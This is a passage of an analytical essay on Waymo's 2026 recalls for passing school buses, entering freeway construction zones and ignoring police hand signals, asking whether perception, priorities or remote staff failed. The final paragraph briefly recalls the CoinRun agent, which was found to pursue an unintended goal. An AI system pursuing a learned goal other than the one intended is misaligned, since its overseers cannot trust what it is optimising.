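Two other recalls in 2026 differ in how clear it is whether detection or response failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, so the detection worked and the response was wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that entered construction zones on freeways. Waymo attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It said the cars had not recognised ramp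 closure signs in six cases in Phoenix in April, but for seven cases in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, when cars drove between the cones, it gave both explanations without choosing between them.

### What happened after the fix

On January 12, 2026, about two months after the update, another Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin, Texas. The car had no passengers and was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

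The monitoring had worked up to that point, since the car stopped and referred the question to a remote agent instead of guessing. The agent then made the category error. To a bystander, this would have looked just like the defect in the recall, in which a car stops for a bus and then sets off too soon. Changing the ranking of priorities could not have prevented this failure, but better training for remote staff might have, as might a rule that the car stays stopped while the bus's stop arm is extended, whatever the remote agent replies.

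The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when school buses were out.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency has not yet determined what caused them. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo's reply that it has "received no citations since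 March".

Outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's later school bus incidents came from perception, driving decisions or remote staff. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a statement in which Waymo described working with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests a perceptual problem, because Waymo would have less need for such data if its cars already recognised the signals reliably. NHTSA had asked the right questions in December 2025, when it requested an account of how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses, an explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation, and a full description of remote assistance's role.

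### Did the repair fail?

Most incidents came after the fix, so the repair was incomplete. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the federal query, perhaps nine months of it in term time.

Suppose there were 10 incidents a month before the fix, or 20 in all. If the agency's count covered the whole period after the fix, 21 incidents in that period would be a majority, even though the rate would have fallen by 77%, to 2.3 a month. Most incidents could also have come after the fix if the rate had stayed the same or risen. Determining whether the rate fell requires the numbers of incidents and of encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

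The lack of citations since March is encouraging but weak evidence. A citation requires somebody to record the car and report it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

The freeway repair did not prevent further incidents. In June, Waymo updated its cars to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down if they might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. For now the remedy is to stay off freeways, which works whether the cars fail to recognise the zones or give them too little weight. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo issued another because its cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It was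 still working on a fix for that problem.

### Beside the safety record

Waymo's cars are still in far fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of who was at fault. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The study is from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers.

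This record is good evidence that the cars are safer overall, but it is almost no evidence of whether the school-bus repair worked, because passing a stopped bus rarely ends in a collision. If each illegal pass had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child (an invented figure), a hundred passes would have about a 1% chance of producing a collision, so the crash statistics would look much the same whether or not the repair had worked.

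The school-bus incidents are equally poor evidence that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall.

Waymo has responded to criticism over the buses by citing its crash record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Koopman takes this reply as a request to overlook an avoidable danger to schoolchildren. The crash record justifies keeping the cars on the road in general, but it's a weaker reply to the Austin district, which asked for a pause only during the hours when children were boarding buses. Waymo would have lost some fares, and passengers some convenience, while the company found out why the fix had not been enough.

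### Is the distinction useful to engineers?

The Austin incidents support distinguishing perceptual errors from wrong goals and bad decisions. A car that ranks its priorities wrongly, a car that can't make out the lights and a remote agent who gives the wrong answer all produce the same illegal pass. Each needs a different repair, and an engineer who doesn't know the cause may change a part that was working. Changing everything at once, as Waymo did on the freeways, is a reasonable way to act fast, but when the incidents recurred, outsiders couldn't tell which part of the repair had fallen short.

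The opposing view, introduced in the first section, is that label sets and alarm thresholds are goals in another form. The detector of unfamiliar input described above raises about 105 false alarms for every real one, and no measurement can show whether that is too many. Somebody has to decide how much needless slowing to accept for a person's safety, and that decision is then built into a part that engineers call perception. Waymo's "priority vehicle" label similarly came with an instruction to get out of the way. ISO 21448 gives this view some support because it groups inadequate specification with inadequate performance.

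A company can't repair every failure of perception by collecting more data. If a car's threshold is wrong, the car will still act on the wrong balance of risks even with a more accurate classifier. But a threshold is easier to inspect than a goal that an agent has learned. An engineer can look up a threshold, argue about it and change it quickly. The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent had no such setting, and found out what it was pursuing only by moving the coin. Waymo's account of the school-bus defect doesn't make clear whether engineers wrote the ranking of priorities as a rule or the software learned it from examples. Engineers could correct a written rule directly, but if the software learned the ranking, they would also have to test it in situations where staying put and making way call for different actions.
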